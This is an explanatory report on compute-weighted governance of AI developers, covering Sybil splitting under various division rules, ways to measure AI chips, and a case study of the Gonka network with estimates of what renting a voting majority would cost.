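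Higher fees don't solve the problem. The cost of an attack grows only with the square root of the cost per wallet, so the DAO would have to quadruple the cost per wallet to double the cost of an attack, and small voters would pay the increase too. Waiting periods stop hasty attacks, but a patient attacker can fill its wallets months in advance. A fee that rose with each additional wallet could work in principle, but the DAO would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

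### Sharing out a pool of computing power

Economists studied splitting in bankruptcy long before blockchains existed. When a firm fails and its creditors claim more than it has left, someone has to divide the remaining assets among them. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) traces the formal model to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, which considered creditors who divide their claims among invented creditors.

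A body that shares out compute faces much the same problem whenever members ask for more than it has. Suppose it has 50 new units and each of the five members asks for as many as it already holds, for a total of 100. Under the proportional rule, it would cut every request by half. It could instead give each member the same amount, up to what that member asked for, which economists call constrained equal awards. Or it could cut every request by the same number of units, but not below zero, which they call constrained equal losses. It could also divide half of the pool equally as a minimum grant and the other half in proportion to requests, or hold a lottery for all 50 units with one ticket per member.

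If A split into five companies that each asked for 8 units, it would get:

| Rule | A as one company | A as five |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 units | 20 units |
| Equal awards | 10.5 units | 27.8 units |
| Equal losses | 29.5 units | 12.2 units |
| Half as equal minimum grants, half proportional | 15 units | 23.9 units |
| Lottery, one ticket per member | 10 units on average | 27.8 units on average |

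Equal awards give small members a larger share of what they request than large members get, which rewards splitting. Equal losses have the opposite effect and reward merging. Under equal losses, D and E would receive 7.5 units if they asked for 20 together, but 1.5 if they asked separately.

De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that the proportional rule is the only bankruptcy rule that resists both splitting and merging. Chen and colleagues later found the same for block rewards, though de Frutos did not need to assume symmetry. She also showed that a continuous, consistent rule that treats equal claims equally resists splitting exactly when the award is a convex function of the claim, and resists merging exactly when it is concave. A rule is consistent if any group of creditors that pools its awards and divides them again by the same rule leaves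 each member with the same amount as before.

Whether some rules reward splitting or merging depends on how much there is to divide. The Talmud rule works like equal awards when the estate is less than half of the total claims and like equal losses when it is more. In one of de Frutos's examples, four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from an estate of 400. The largest creditor gets 125, but it would get 175 in total if it split its claim into two claims of 200. With an estate of 700, the two smallest creditors would gain by merging instead. De Frutos points out that a bank could split its claim by transferring parts of it to its subsidiaries.

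Closing the register to new members would not necessarily help, because existing members can transfer claims to each other. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives the example of three creditors who claim 1, 3 and 3 from an estate of 6. Under equal awards they receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor first transfers one unit of its claim to the first, all three receive 2, so the first two have 4 between them instead of 3.5 and can divide the gain. In the compute-weighted body with a cap of 30 units, A could lend 10 units to E. All of the pair's compute would then count, and their share of the votes would rise from 42% to 48% without any new company joining.

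Ju and colleagues worked out which rules are safe from such transfers. Apart from some oddities, these rules give each member a fixed lump sum plus an amount proportional to its claim. The lump sum may differ from member to member but doesn't depend on the member's own claim. Minimum grants are therefore safe as long as the list of members stays the same, but not when members can add names to it, as the table shows. A body that wants to guarantee every member a basic allocation has to control who can become a member.

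A lottery rewards splitting when it gives each applicant one ticket, which is how people usually imagine a fair lottery. Bitcoin's lottery works differently and doesn't reward splitting.

Proportional division, however, rewards exaggerated claims. If A asked for 41 units instead of 40, it would receive about 0.3 units more. Zumer and colleagues studied what happens when creditors have to pay to support their claims, with false claims costing at least as much per unit as true ones. They found that the proportional rule ensures honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and making a false one costs at least as much as the amount claimed. A relative of the Talmud rule ensures honest claims over a much wider range of costs, but it can't resist both splitting and merging, since only the proportional rule does. The founders would therefore have to choose between protection against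 false names and protection against false amounts. If they chose the proportional rule, they would depend heavily on cheap and accurate measurement of compute.

### When a split changes bargaining power but not votes

Even with a linear rule, a member's power may not match its share of the votes. If a decision needs every vote, a member with 1% can block it just as well as a member with 90%. Game theorists call the number of votes needed to pass a decision the quota, and they measure power with indices such as the Banzhaf index. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning combinations of members that would fall short of the quota if that member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

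*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) discusses a body with three members who have 2 votes each and a quota of 6. All three must agree to pass a decision, so each has a power index of 1/3. If one of them splits into two members with 1 vote each, all four must agree and each has an index of 1/4. The member that split now has a combined index of 1/2, but its real influence over decisions hasn't changed, because it can still block any decision and still can't pass one without the other two.

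Splitting can also lower the index. With a quota of 5, the same split takes the owner from 1/3 to 1/4, and with a quota of 4 it makes no difference. In the compute-weighted body with a simple majority, A has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 as one company, more than its 40% of the votes. As five equal companies it has only 36%. (E has 8% of the votes and an index of zero at first, because no combination of the others ever falls short of a majority by 8 votes or fewer.)

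Whether this matters depends on what the index is used for. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) point out in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that a split may not change influence, since the parts still vote as a bloc. But it does matter if members can extract payments or favours for their votes. Suppose a decision needs unanimity and everyone who signs gets an equal payment from a common fund. In the three-member body, a member that split in two would collect half of the fund. The same could happen informally if every member whose consent is necessary negotiated its own concession, such as an exemption from an audit or first access to new chips.

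Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting into two parts can at most double a member's index, but splitting into more parts can raise it further. If one member had 91 votes, nine others had 1 each and the quota was 100, each of the ten would have an index of 1/10. By splitting into 91 parts, the large member could raise its combined index to 91/100. The difficulty of finding a profitable split would be little protection in a body with a few dozen members and whole-number votes. Checking whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but Aziz and colleagues also give a method that is efficient when the numbers are small.

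A body can avoid rewarding splitting by never tying money, chips or concessions to a power index or to the number of signatures. If it allocates these benefits in proportion to compute and uses votes only to decide whether a proposal passes, members still gain nothing in practice by splitting under a linear rule.

### Restraining the largest members

The linear rule removes the gain from splitting, but it leaves A with 40% of the votes. *Voting with Time Commitment for Decentralized Governance* (Mohan, Khezr and Berg, 2024) proved that no DAO voting system can resist both Sybil attacks and rule by the wealthy if votes depend only on the number of tokens. The same trade-off would apply to compute. Any formula that gives A less than its proportional share has to treat 40 units in one company differently from 40 units split among four, and A can choose whether to appear as one company or four.

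Mohan and colleagues propose bond voting, which adds time as a second resource. Voters lock up their tokens, and a longer lock gives more votes per token. Berg, in *Using time to make better collective decisions*, gives the example of someone with 100 tokens who can double or triple their voting power by locking them for two or three periods. Splitting tokens across wallets gains nothing, because each token gets the same multiplier for a given lock length in any wallet. Large holders may get less than their proportional share of votes, but only if they have better uses for their tokens and so choose shorter locks.

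A compute-weighted body might copy this by giving extra votes for chips that members commit to some public purpose for a year or more. It is unclear whether this would restrain the largest developers. They have profitable uses for their chips, as Mohan and colleagues require, but they also have the most to gain from controlling their overseer. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026), which compares voting systems for a DAO, concludes that adding time or reputation reduces some risks but does not remove the incentive for fake identities or capture.

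Another option, which Bennett and colleagues recommend for DAOs, is to require a majority in two chambers, one using a concave rule and the other a linear rule. In the five-member body, A could split into ten companies and win 57% of the square-root chamber, but it would still have only 40% of the linear chamber and could not pass anything alone. However, its majority in the square-root chamber would let it block any proposal, a veto it did not have as a single company under a linear rule. The other members could therefore stop new rules that A wanted but could not impose any on A, which is a serious drawback in a body whose main job is to restrain developers.

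Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring a quorum of verified people in addition to the token vote. More generally, they find that a concave rule does hold back large owners when something limits how many accounts each can use. For DAOs, they propose setting that limit with systems that try to issue one credential per person, though they warn that an attacker could buy credentials if the prize were large enough.

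Token holders on the Cosmos Hub blockchain can delegate their stake to validators, who vote on behalf of anyone who doesn't vote directly. In 2025 the ten largest validators had 47.39% of the voting power, and the exchange Coinbase had nearly 15%. *Validator Vote Power Cap* (Govmos, 2025) proposed that no validator could cast more than 3% of the total on behalf of others. A company with 15% could get around this cap by running five validators with 3% each, and participants in the discussion quickly raised the problem of duplication.

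Govmos agreed that software could not detect duplicate validators and proposed to rely on the law. A written constitution would ban them, and anyone who proved a violation would receive part of the penalty. Govmos thought this workable because the cap would affect only a few well-known companies with reputations to lose. One critic preferred a form of quadratic voting with a closed list of approved validators, which Govmos rejected because a public blockchain has to stay open. Both proposals relied on identifying validators, either by investigating them after the fact or by vetting them before they joined. Gonka, which weights votes by AI computing power, also has a 30% limit and so faces the same difficulty.

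The US could not evade Intelsat's cap on its share of votes by splitting, because it could not register as two countries. A developer can split into several companies, so if the founders of a compute-weighted body want to limit it to 30% of the votes, they need to know which companies it controls. Otherwise, they have to accept that a developer with 40% of the compute gets 40% of the votes, and one with 60% can decide everything that needs a simple majority.

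## Whether AI computing power can be counted reliably

All the percentages in the five-member example take A's 40 units for granted. In practice, somebody has to establish that figure. AI compute meets the counting premise less well than Bitcoin's hash power does:

| Property | Bitcoin hash power | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Anyone can check a solution with one hash | Checkers need inspections, special hardware or complicated proofs |
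| Common unit | One hash | None; chips differ in speed, memory and connections |
| Credit to one party | The work includes the address that receives the reward | Owner, cloud operator and tenant can all claim the same chip |
| Resistance to short-term renting | A renter's influence lasts as long as the rental | A vote won with a day's rental can bind members for years |

### What "compute held" could mean

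A rule of one vote per unit of "compute held" has at least four possible meanings, including chips owned and chips rented. If one company buys 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and leases them to another, the buyer gets the votes when the governing body counts chips owned, and the lessee gets them when it counts chips rented.

The body could also count operations performed in a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers commonly achieve about half of a chip's theoretical speed in training. At that rate, the 10,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The body could instead count only the operations spent on one training run. A 90-day run on those chips would use about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a company that used the same chips to answer customers' questions would get no weight.

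Whether chips are counted for their owners or their users could decide who controls the governing body. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about 25%. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. If votes followed ownership, these two developers would have hardly any, and the cloud companies would hold the votes for the chips the developers use.

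Counting operations would encourage members to run pointless calculations at night. Counting each member's largest training run would match how AI laws set thresholds, but it would again reward splitting. A developer with three equally large runs would get credit for only one, and could triple its votes by moving each run to a separate subsidiary.

The body would also need a conversion rate between types of chips. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents, but warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. Memory and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train. Members with many chips of one type would argue for a rate that favors that type.

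### Three claims on the same chips

Suppose an investment fund owns 10,000 chips, a cloud company runs them, and a developer rents them. All three are members of the body, and the other members have 30,000 chips between them. If each of the three reports the 10,000 as its own, the declared total is 60,000, although only 40,000 chips exist. The three then have half the votes instead of a quarter. None of them has lied, because each can produce a genuine invoice or contract.

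A single developer could deliberately have its chips counted more than once. It could lease its 10,000 chips from one subsidiary to another until ten companies had a claim to them. Together, the companies would report 100,000 chips and have 77% of the votes. A linear weight rule wouldn't prevent this, because it only removes the gain from dividing chips among companies.

To prevent this, the body could credit each chip by the hour, to the one member that has the right to decide what the chip runs in that hour. A member's weight would be the sum, over all chips, of

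(the chip's rating) × (hours credited to the member) / (hours in the counting period).

The total hours credited for a chip could not exceed the hours in the period. If the developer rented all 10,000 chips for three months of the year and the cloud company found no tenant for the other nine, the developer would get credit for 2,500 chips, the cloud company for 7,500 and the fund for none. If two members claimed the same hour on a chip, neither would get credit until they resolved the dispute, so both would have a reason to file matching contracts.

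Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the compute they own separately from the compute they use. The body could compare the two declarations, since the tenants of a data centre can't use more chips than its owner has. But it would need a serial number for every chip and a copy of every large lease, so it would already be looking into who does business with whom, which the blockchain method was supposed to make unnecessary.

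### Votes rented for a day

If rented chips count toward the renter's votes rather than the owner's, a member can buy votes by renting more. A member with 40 of the body's 100 units of computing power lacks a majority, but if it rents 21 units from a cloud company outside the body, it has 61 of 121, or 50.4%.

Suppose each unit is 1,000 H100s. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports that the median asking price for one H100 on the rental site vast.ai was $4.18 an hour on May 31, 2026. At that price, renting 21,000 H100s for the day of the vote would cost A about $2.1 million, while buying them would cost hundreds of millions. A wouldn't need to run anything on the chips. But vast.ai listed only ten H100 offers on May 31, so A would have to arrange such a large order well ahead with a big cloud company and would probably pay more.

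Averaging compute over the year before the vote would mostly solve this problem. Renting 21,000 chips for one day adds only about 58 chips to A's annual average. To get its majority, A would have to rent them all year, which would cost about $770 million at the same price. But a member that doubles its fleet would have to wait a year for full credit. Counting chips on a surprise date gives the same result on average, but any single count depends more on luck.

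Events in 2026 showed how quickly rented compute can move. Pearl, a blockchain that rewards miners for multiplying matrices (the main arithmetic in AI), launched on April 27. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026) describes how miners rented graphics cards for well under a dollar an hour and used them on the network. Basu estimated that by the end of May, Pearl had as much computing power as 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards, some of it rented and some owned.

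On vast.ai, prices for cheaper cards rose 38% and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. Prices for data-centre chips, which few miners used, rose about 15% over the same period. Basu therefore attributes about 23 percentage points of the price increase for cheaper cards to Pearl, assuming that both prices would otherwise have followed the same trend.

### Inventories, registries and outside estimates

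The simplest measure is a member's own list of its chips. A registry would also record each chip's serial number, owner and location, so two members could not list the same chip unnoticed. Baker and colleagues consider a registry of individual chips helpful for verification but not strictly necessary.

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. In November 2026 it was still under consideration for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that companies can move chips away before an expected inspection.

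If votes depended on chips, members would have the opposite incentive, to bring chips in. Inspectors could count the same truckload at two sites in one week unless they recorded serial numbers. The bill would also be a poor basis for a complete registry because it covers only chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries.

Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five ways of checking where chips are: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and location signals. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of them said that only in-person inspections and one type of location signal were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software was not secure enough. Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, but counting votes by computing power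 would require evidence that the customer can't alter.

Outside estimates don't depend on the members' cooperation. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. It puts Google's own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the other estimates stayed the same, Google's share of the world total would be about 22% at the bottom of that range and 27% at the top.

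The estimates also leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, they would equal nearly half of Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies. An outside estimate could expose a member that claimed twice as many chips as it could have bought, but it would be too imprecise to settle a close vote.

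### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

A chip can also provide evidence about itself through attestation, in which it uses a built-in key to sign a statement about what it is or what it is running. If the body sends out a fresh random number and gets it back signed by 10,000 different chips, the member has access to at least 10,000 genuine keys. The body can also time the replies. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server that sent the request. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining this timing check with a central chip registry.

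Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, that the company could build the required tracking, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A member that did this could answer for chips that were broken or that it had already sold, which would be a Sybil attack with invented chips instead of invented companies. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, but have tried this only on a small scale. Even a secure key identifies only the chip that replied, so the member that should get the votes would still have to be established separately.

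Monitoring devices outside the chips could show more about how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner has declared, and sensors that record power use. They think chip-hours would be fairly easy to count, for example with an electricity meter for each server. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

Operations are harder to count, because a chip's output for a given amount of power depends on the workload. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers, one that can do 100 operations of workload X or 200 of workload Y, and another that can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. The owner gives each server the workload it does best, for 400 operations in total, but declares that each did the other workload, for a total of 200. The declaration seems to account for both servers, and the other 200 operations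 stay hidden. Inspectors could counter this by accepting only declarations in which the servers are used efficiently.

Meters and taps also can't detect a data centre that nobody has declared. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Many of the devices they describe don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wide disagreement among experts about building verification into AI hardware. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

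### Proofs of useful work

A Bitcoin block proves that somebody spent computing power, but the hashes have no other use. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, get a similar proof out of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a miner wants the product of two matrices X and Y, each with *n* rows and *n* columns:

1. The miner hashes X and Y together with a fresh random number. The result determines two "noise" matrices, E and F, so the miner can't know them in advance.
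2. The miner multiplies X + E by Y + F in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. Each hash is a lottery ticket, which wins if it falls below a target.
3. The miner removes the noise to get the product it wanted: XY = (X + E)(Y + F) − XF − E(Y + F).

With ordinary random noise, the third step would take two more full multiplications, so an honest miner would do three times as much work as a cheat who wanted only the lottery tickets. Komargodski and Weinstein solve this by building each noise matrix from two thin ones, only *r* numbers wide. Multiplying by a thin matrix takes about *n*²*r* steps instead of *n*³. If *n* is 8,192 and *r* is 64, that is less than 1% of the steps in a full multiplication.

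However, thin noise could let a miner cheat by choosing matrices full of zeros and quickly multiplying the noise alone. The lottery tickets therefore come from the intermediate results as well as the final product. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that nobody can compute all of these results much faster than by doing the full multiplication, whatever X and Y contain. As in Bitcoin, others check only the winning tickets and estimate the work done from the number of wins.

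In theory, the extra work becomes negligible for large matrices. In benchmarks with matrix sizes from the Llama and DeepSeek language models, the method was 7.8% to 34.3% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard software for matrix calculations. Compared with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, it ranged from 22% slower to 32% faster. The method works only with whole numbers so far. Extending it to floating-point numbers, which developers generally use for training, is an open problem.

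Pearl uses this method and lets miners choose their own matrices. Basu submitted work based on random matrices, and a mining pool accepted all 44 of the winning results. The most common mining program also appeared to contain no code for running AI models. Pearl's rules permit this, but it undermines the claim that the work is useful. Philpot found that most of the work had no paying customer.

For counting votes, it matters less that the matrices are random, because a chip that can multiply them could also multiply useful ones. More seriously, the proof measures little besides arithmetic. Mining Pearl takes little memory and no fast connections between chips, so it suits cards unfit for large-scale training, according to Philpot. Basu classed about 61% of 8,012 sampled machines as low-end or mid-range, judging by their speed, and under 4% as data-centre hardware. If votes followed these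 proofs, the owner of a warehouse of gaming cards could get more votes than the owner of a cluster capable of training a frontier model.

The proof also counts for whichever name the miner enters, whether the miner owns or rents the hardware. As with Douceur's entry tests, the body would have to test everyone at the same moment, or members could take turns using the same rented chips. The blockchain network Gonka also uses timed computing tests.

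### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to show that a training run stayed under 10²⁶ operations while keeping the model secret. At present, regulators have to rely on developers' own reports of such figures. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed an alternative in June 2026:

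1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training data, the model's starting values and the training procedure. It can't change any of these later without someone noticing.
2. During training, the chips hash many of their intermediate results, and a device owned by the auditor records hashes of the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor picks training steps at random. The developer repeats the relevant calculations and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes. Checking 4,605 random entries of a result would almost certainly reveal a deviation that affected 1% of them.
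4. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total, and the developer can't produce a valid proof if the total exceeds a ceiling it declared at the start.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2% to 10% for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the increase comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which normal training doesn't require. Baker and colleagues estimate that earlier methods would have multiplied the cost of training by roughly 500,000.

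The low figure is for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors, for a model with even a million parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each word.

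Even a finished system would count only the operations in a declared training run. It would miss chips that were serving customers or sitting idle, and any run the developer kept secret. If votes depended on this count, a developer could also gain votes by training a model for longer than necessary.

### One figure for votes and duties

A developer has a reason to overstate its compute when compute brings votes, and to understate it when compute brings safety duties. The available methods deal with these errors unequally:

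| Method | Overstated compute | Understated compute | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own lists | Missed | Missed | In use |
| Registry with inspections | Caught, if inspectors check serial numbers | Caught only at known sites | Proposed |
| Outside estimates | Caught if large | Caught if large | In use |
| Attestation | Caught, unless someone extracts keys | Missed, because chips can stay silent | Available on some chips, probably hackable |
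| Network taps and power meters | Caught | Caught only at known sites | Mostly research |
| Proofs of useful work | Caught | Missed | Running on Pearl |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Caught for declared runs | Missed for secret runs | Research |

Overstatement is easier to prevent than understatement because the body can refuse to credit any chip that a member hasn't proved it has. A member that wants votes will provide that proof, but one that wants to escape duties can leave its chips unreported.

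The body could use a single compute figure to assign both votes and duties, so that a member that hid chips would lose votes. Suppose the votes from one unit of compute are worth $3 million a year to a member, and the duties attached to that unit cost it $2 million a year. With separate figures, the member gains $3 million for each unit it invents in the count for votes and saves $2 million for each unit it hides from the count for duties. With a single figure, it gains only $1 million for each unit it invents and loses $1 million for each unit it hides.

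This helps because a smaller expected penalty is enough to deter lying. But A still has a reason to overstate, and its incentives cancel out only if votes and duties are worth exactly the same. Their values would also change over time, so A might prefer to overstate before a close vote, when a few extra units could be worth a great deal, and to understate in a quiet year. Zumer and colleagues' conditions for honest claims under the proportional rule are similarly hard to meet.

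Using a single declared figure for both votes and duties works badly when duties depend on a threshold. If duties begin above 10 units, A can claim 50 units instead of 40 without taking on any new duties, and E can claim 10 instead of 8. D, which has 12, can declare 10 and avoid every duty while losing two units' worth of votes. A levy proportional to declared compute would discourage members of every size from overstating, and unlike a threshold, it would give no member a reason to split into smaller ones.

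A developer can still get around the single figure by using two companies. One joins the body and declares all its chips to get the votes, while the other stays outside and declares nothing. The first company's figure would be accurate, so the body would have to find the second company and show that the same developer controls both.

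## A network that already votes by AI computing power

Gonka is a blockchain network whose participants run AI models for paying users. It faces these measurement problems because its votes depend on AI computing power. The participants who supply the chips, known as hosts, vote on software upgrades, spending from a shared fund and which AI models the network offers. *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute* (Matveeva, 2026) reports that the network had more than 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in over 26 countries in April 2026.

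### How Gonka measures computing power

The original method comes from a 2025 design paper by Gonka's team, Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues, in *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*. All hosts take the same test at the same time, in a short round called a sprint:

1. The latest state of the blockchain supplies a random number that nobody could know in advance. Every host uses it to build the same transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), with about 5.5 billion random parameters, and the same target, a list of numbers.
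2. A host combines the random number with its own public key and a nonce to make an input. It runs the transformer on this input and shuffles the numbers in the output, in an order that also depends on the nonce.
3. If the shuffled output is close enough to the target, the host keeps the nonce. About 1 in 900 nonces succeeds.
4. The host submits its successful nonces, and other participants rerun them.

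The new parameters in each sprint stop hosts from preparing in advance, and the shuffling stops them from using a near miss to guide their search. Gadaev and colleagues knew of no shortcut but did not prove that none exists. Checking takes about 1/900 of the original work because the checkers rerun only the successes.

Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest host's results occasionally fail the check. The checkers test whether a host has too many failures to be explained by chance. For example, if one in 100,000 honest results fails and a host submits 10,000 nonces, three or more failures would happen by chance in only about one in 6,500 such batches. If the failures are too improbable, the host loses credit for the whole batch. Otherwise, its share of the votes is its number of valid nonces divided by the total from all hosts.

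This rule is linear, so a host gains nothing by splitting its GPUs among several keys. Because the input includes the host's key and all hosts work simultaneously, a GPU also can't earn full credit under two names, as a machine could in Douceur's entry tests.

### What has changed since the design paper

According to Gonka's *Glossary*, a host's weight now depends on how many nonces it processes, not on how many come close to a target. Each epoch lasts about 23 hours and ends with a sprint that sets the weights for the next epoch.

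Since February 2026, hosts have also taken the test with a language model that they serve to customers, after random changes to its inner layers. Gonka's *Announcements* (2026) show that the new test reduced the weight advantage of a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, over an H100 from 74% to 3%.

In April the network began to allow several language models, each with a coefficient that converts work into weight. Hosts set these coefficients by vote. In May they cut the coefficient for Kimi K2.6 from 1.26 to 0.78, which reduced the weight hosts earned with that model by about 38%. By August, a server with eight B200s could earn 2.96 times the weight of one with eight H100s, if each ran the model that suited it best. Six months earlier, the same two servers would have earned about the same weight.

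The measurement has also had security flaws. In July, Gonka disclosed that a host could inflate its weight, and therefore its votes and rewards, by passing off copies of the same work as new work. One host was already doing this.

### Six safeguards

Gonka has added several safeguards to plain proportional voting:

| Safeguard | How it works | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | A host gets 20% of its weight freely and must lock up coins for the rest | Cheating hosts would otherwise have little to lose |
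| Random re-checks | Hosts repeat the test at unpredictable times | A host could have its chips only during the sprint |
| Paid challenges (October 2026) | An approved challenger can make a host run the test at full capacity until the next sprint | Other checks can miss a gap between claimed and available chips |
| Previous-epoch rule (October 2026) | Only compute confirmed in the previous epoch carries votes | A sudden rise in claimed compute brought immediate power |
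| Guardians | Three validators run by the project team get extra weight, about 25% of the total together | A small network is cheap to take over |
| 30% limit | No host can have more than 30% of the weight | One large host could dominate |

The required collateral is so low that the documented rate may be a mistake. Gonka's *Collateral* gives a rate of 3,360 ngonka per 1,000 units of weight, and one GNK, the network's coin, is a billion ngonka. In February, a proposal to set the collateral at about 10 GNK per H100 failed because too few hosts voted.

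In a paid challenge, the challenger locks up a payment, which goes to the host if the host passes. If the host fails, the challenger gets the money back and the host pays a penalty.

The guardians are supposed to be temporary. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* explains that they lose their extra weight when the network's total reaches 15 million units, but in September 2026 the total was about 420,000. Hosts can vote to change the threshold.

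### Can one owner get around the 30% limit?

The limit applies to each host, which is an account with its own key, so it has the same weakness as other caps. A company with half of the network's computing power could register as two hosts with 25% each and keep its half.

Gonka's documentation contains no rule that links such accounts. Guidance from July 2026 advised people with several nodes to delegate to their own node if they did not run a particular model on all of them, which suggests that one operator may have several hosts. However, Gonka's *FAQ* warns that the software includes undocumented logic. The documentation therefore suggests, but does not establish, that one owner can pass the limit with two hosts.

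For a few weeks in early 2026, Gonka restricted participation to an approved list of hosts. A host's declared chips had to match common configurations, and its weight had to be below 150% of what others achieved with comparable chips. Because these criteria concerned hardware, a company with two genuine hosts could have had both approved.

The guardians are a visible case of several hosts under common control. They have three separate keys, but the same project team runs them all. Gonka presents the need for coordination among them as a protection against abuse, but this offers little reassurance because the team can coordinate all three itself.

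### What it would cost to rent a majority

The cost depends on the size of the network. In September 2026, a proposal received 25,291 votes, which Gonka described as roughly 6% of the total weight, so the total was about 420,000. The guardians have about a quarter of that, which leaves about 315,000 for ordinary hosts. An H100 earned 254.5 units of weight in February, and at that rate the ordinary hosts have the equivalent of about 1,240 H100s.

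This estimate is rough because the network has changed its coefficients since February. If Matveeva's 4,000 GPUs were all still active and each equalled an H100, the costs below would be about three times as high. Coinlive reported 10,729 H100-equivalents in December 2025, but that was before the new test.

For prices, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. Short rentals usually cost more, so the table uses the $4.18 that Basu found on vast.ai. It shows what an attacker would pay for half of the votes if all the other hosts kept their chips and voted:

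| Safeguards in force | H100s needed | Rental time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint only | 1,240 | 2 hours (assumed) | $10,000 |
| Random re-checks added | 1,240 | 23 hours | $119,000 |
| Previous-epoch rule added | 1,240 | 46 hours | $238,000 |
| Guardians added | 2,480 | 46 hours | $477,000 |

Random re-checks force the attacker to keep the chips for the whole epoch. If it only had to pass a sprint, it could return them almost immediately. Under the previous-epoch rule, a new host has no votes in its first epoch, so the attacker also has to pay for a second epoch and time its proposal so that voting closes during that epoch.

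The guardians' weight is always a third of the combined weight of everyone else, including the attacker. The attacker therefore needs two thirds of that combined weight to get half of all votes, which means having twice as many chips as the honest hosts.

The other three safeguards add almost nothing to the attacker's cost. The collateral would be about 0.002 GNK at the documented rate. A paid challenge is no threat to an attacker that really has the chips, and would even earn it some money. To get around the 30% limit, the attacker would have to register three hosts instead of one. If the limit applied to owners instead of hosts, no amount of renting would be enough, because the attacker could hold at most 22.5% of all votes (30% of the three quarters that don't belong to the guardians).

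The attacker would also earn ordinary rewards from the first epoch, which would reduce the net cost. The size of the reduction is unclear because, according to Gonka, GNK is not traded on any exchange.

A bare majority may not be enough to pass a proposal, because it fails if 33.4% of the votes are "no with veto". Against united opposition, the attacker would need two thirds of all votes. Because the guardians hold a quarter of the votes, that would take about 9,800 H100s and $1.9 million. Blocking other people's proposals would take only about 1,000 H100s and $190,000.

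Finding the chips might be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that on-demand GPU capacity had sold out. But at least two companies advertise GPU rentals specifically for Gonka, in Gcore's *Mine Crypto for AI Inference with Gonka.ai* and Spheron's *Rent GPUs for gonka.ai*. Gcore verifies customers' identities before they start, so a cloud company may know who is behind a host even if that person is anonymous on the network.

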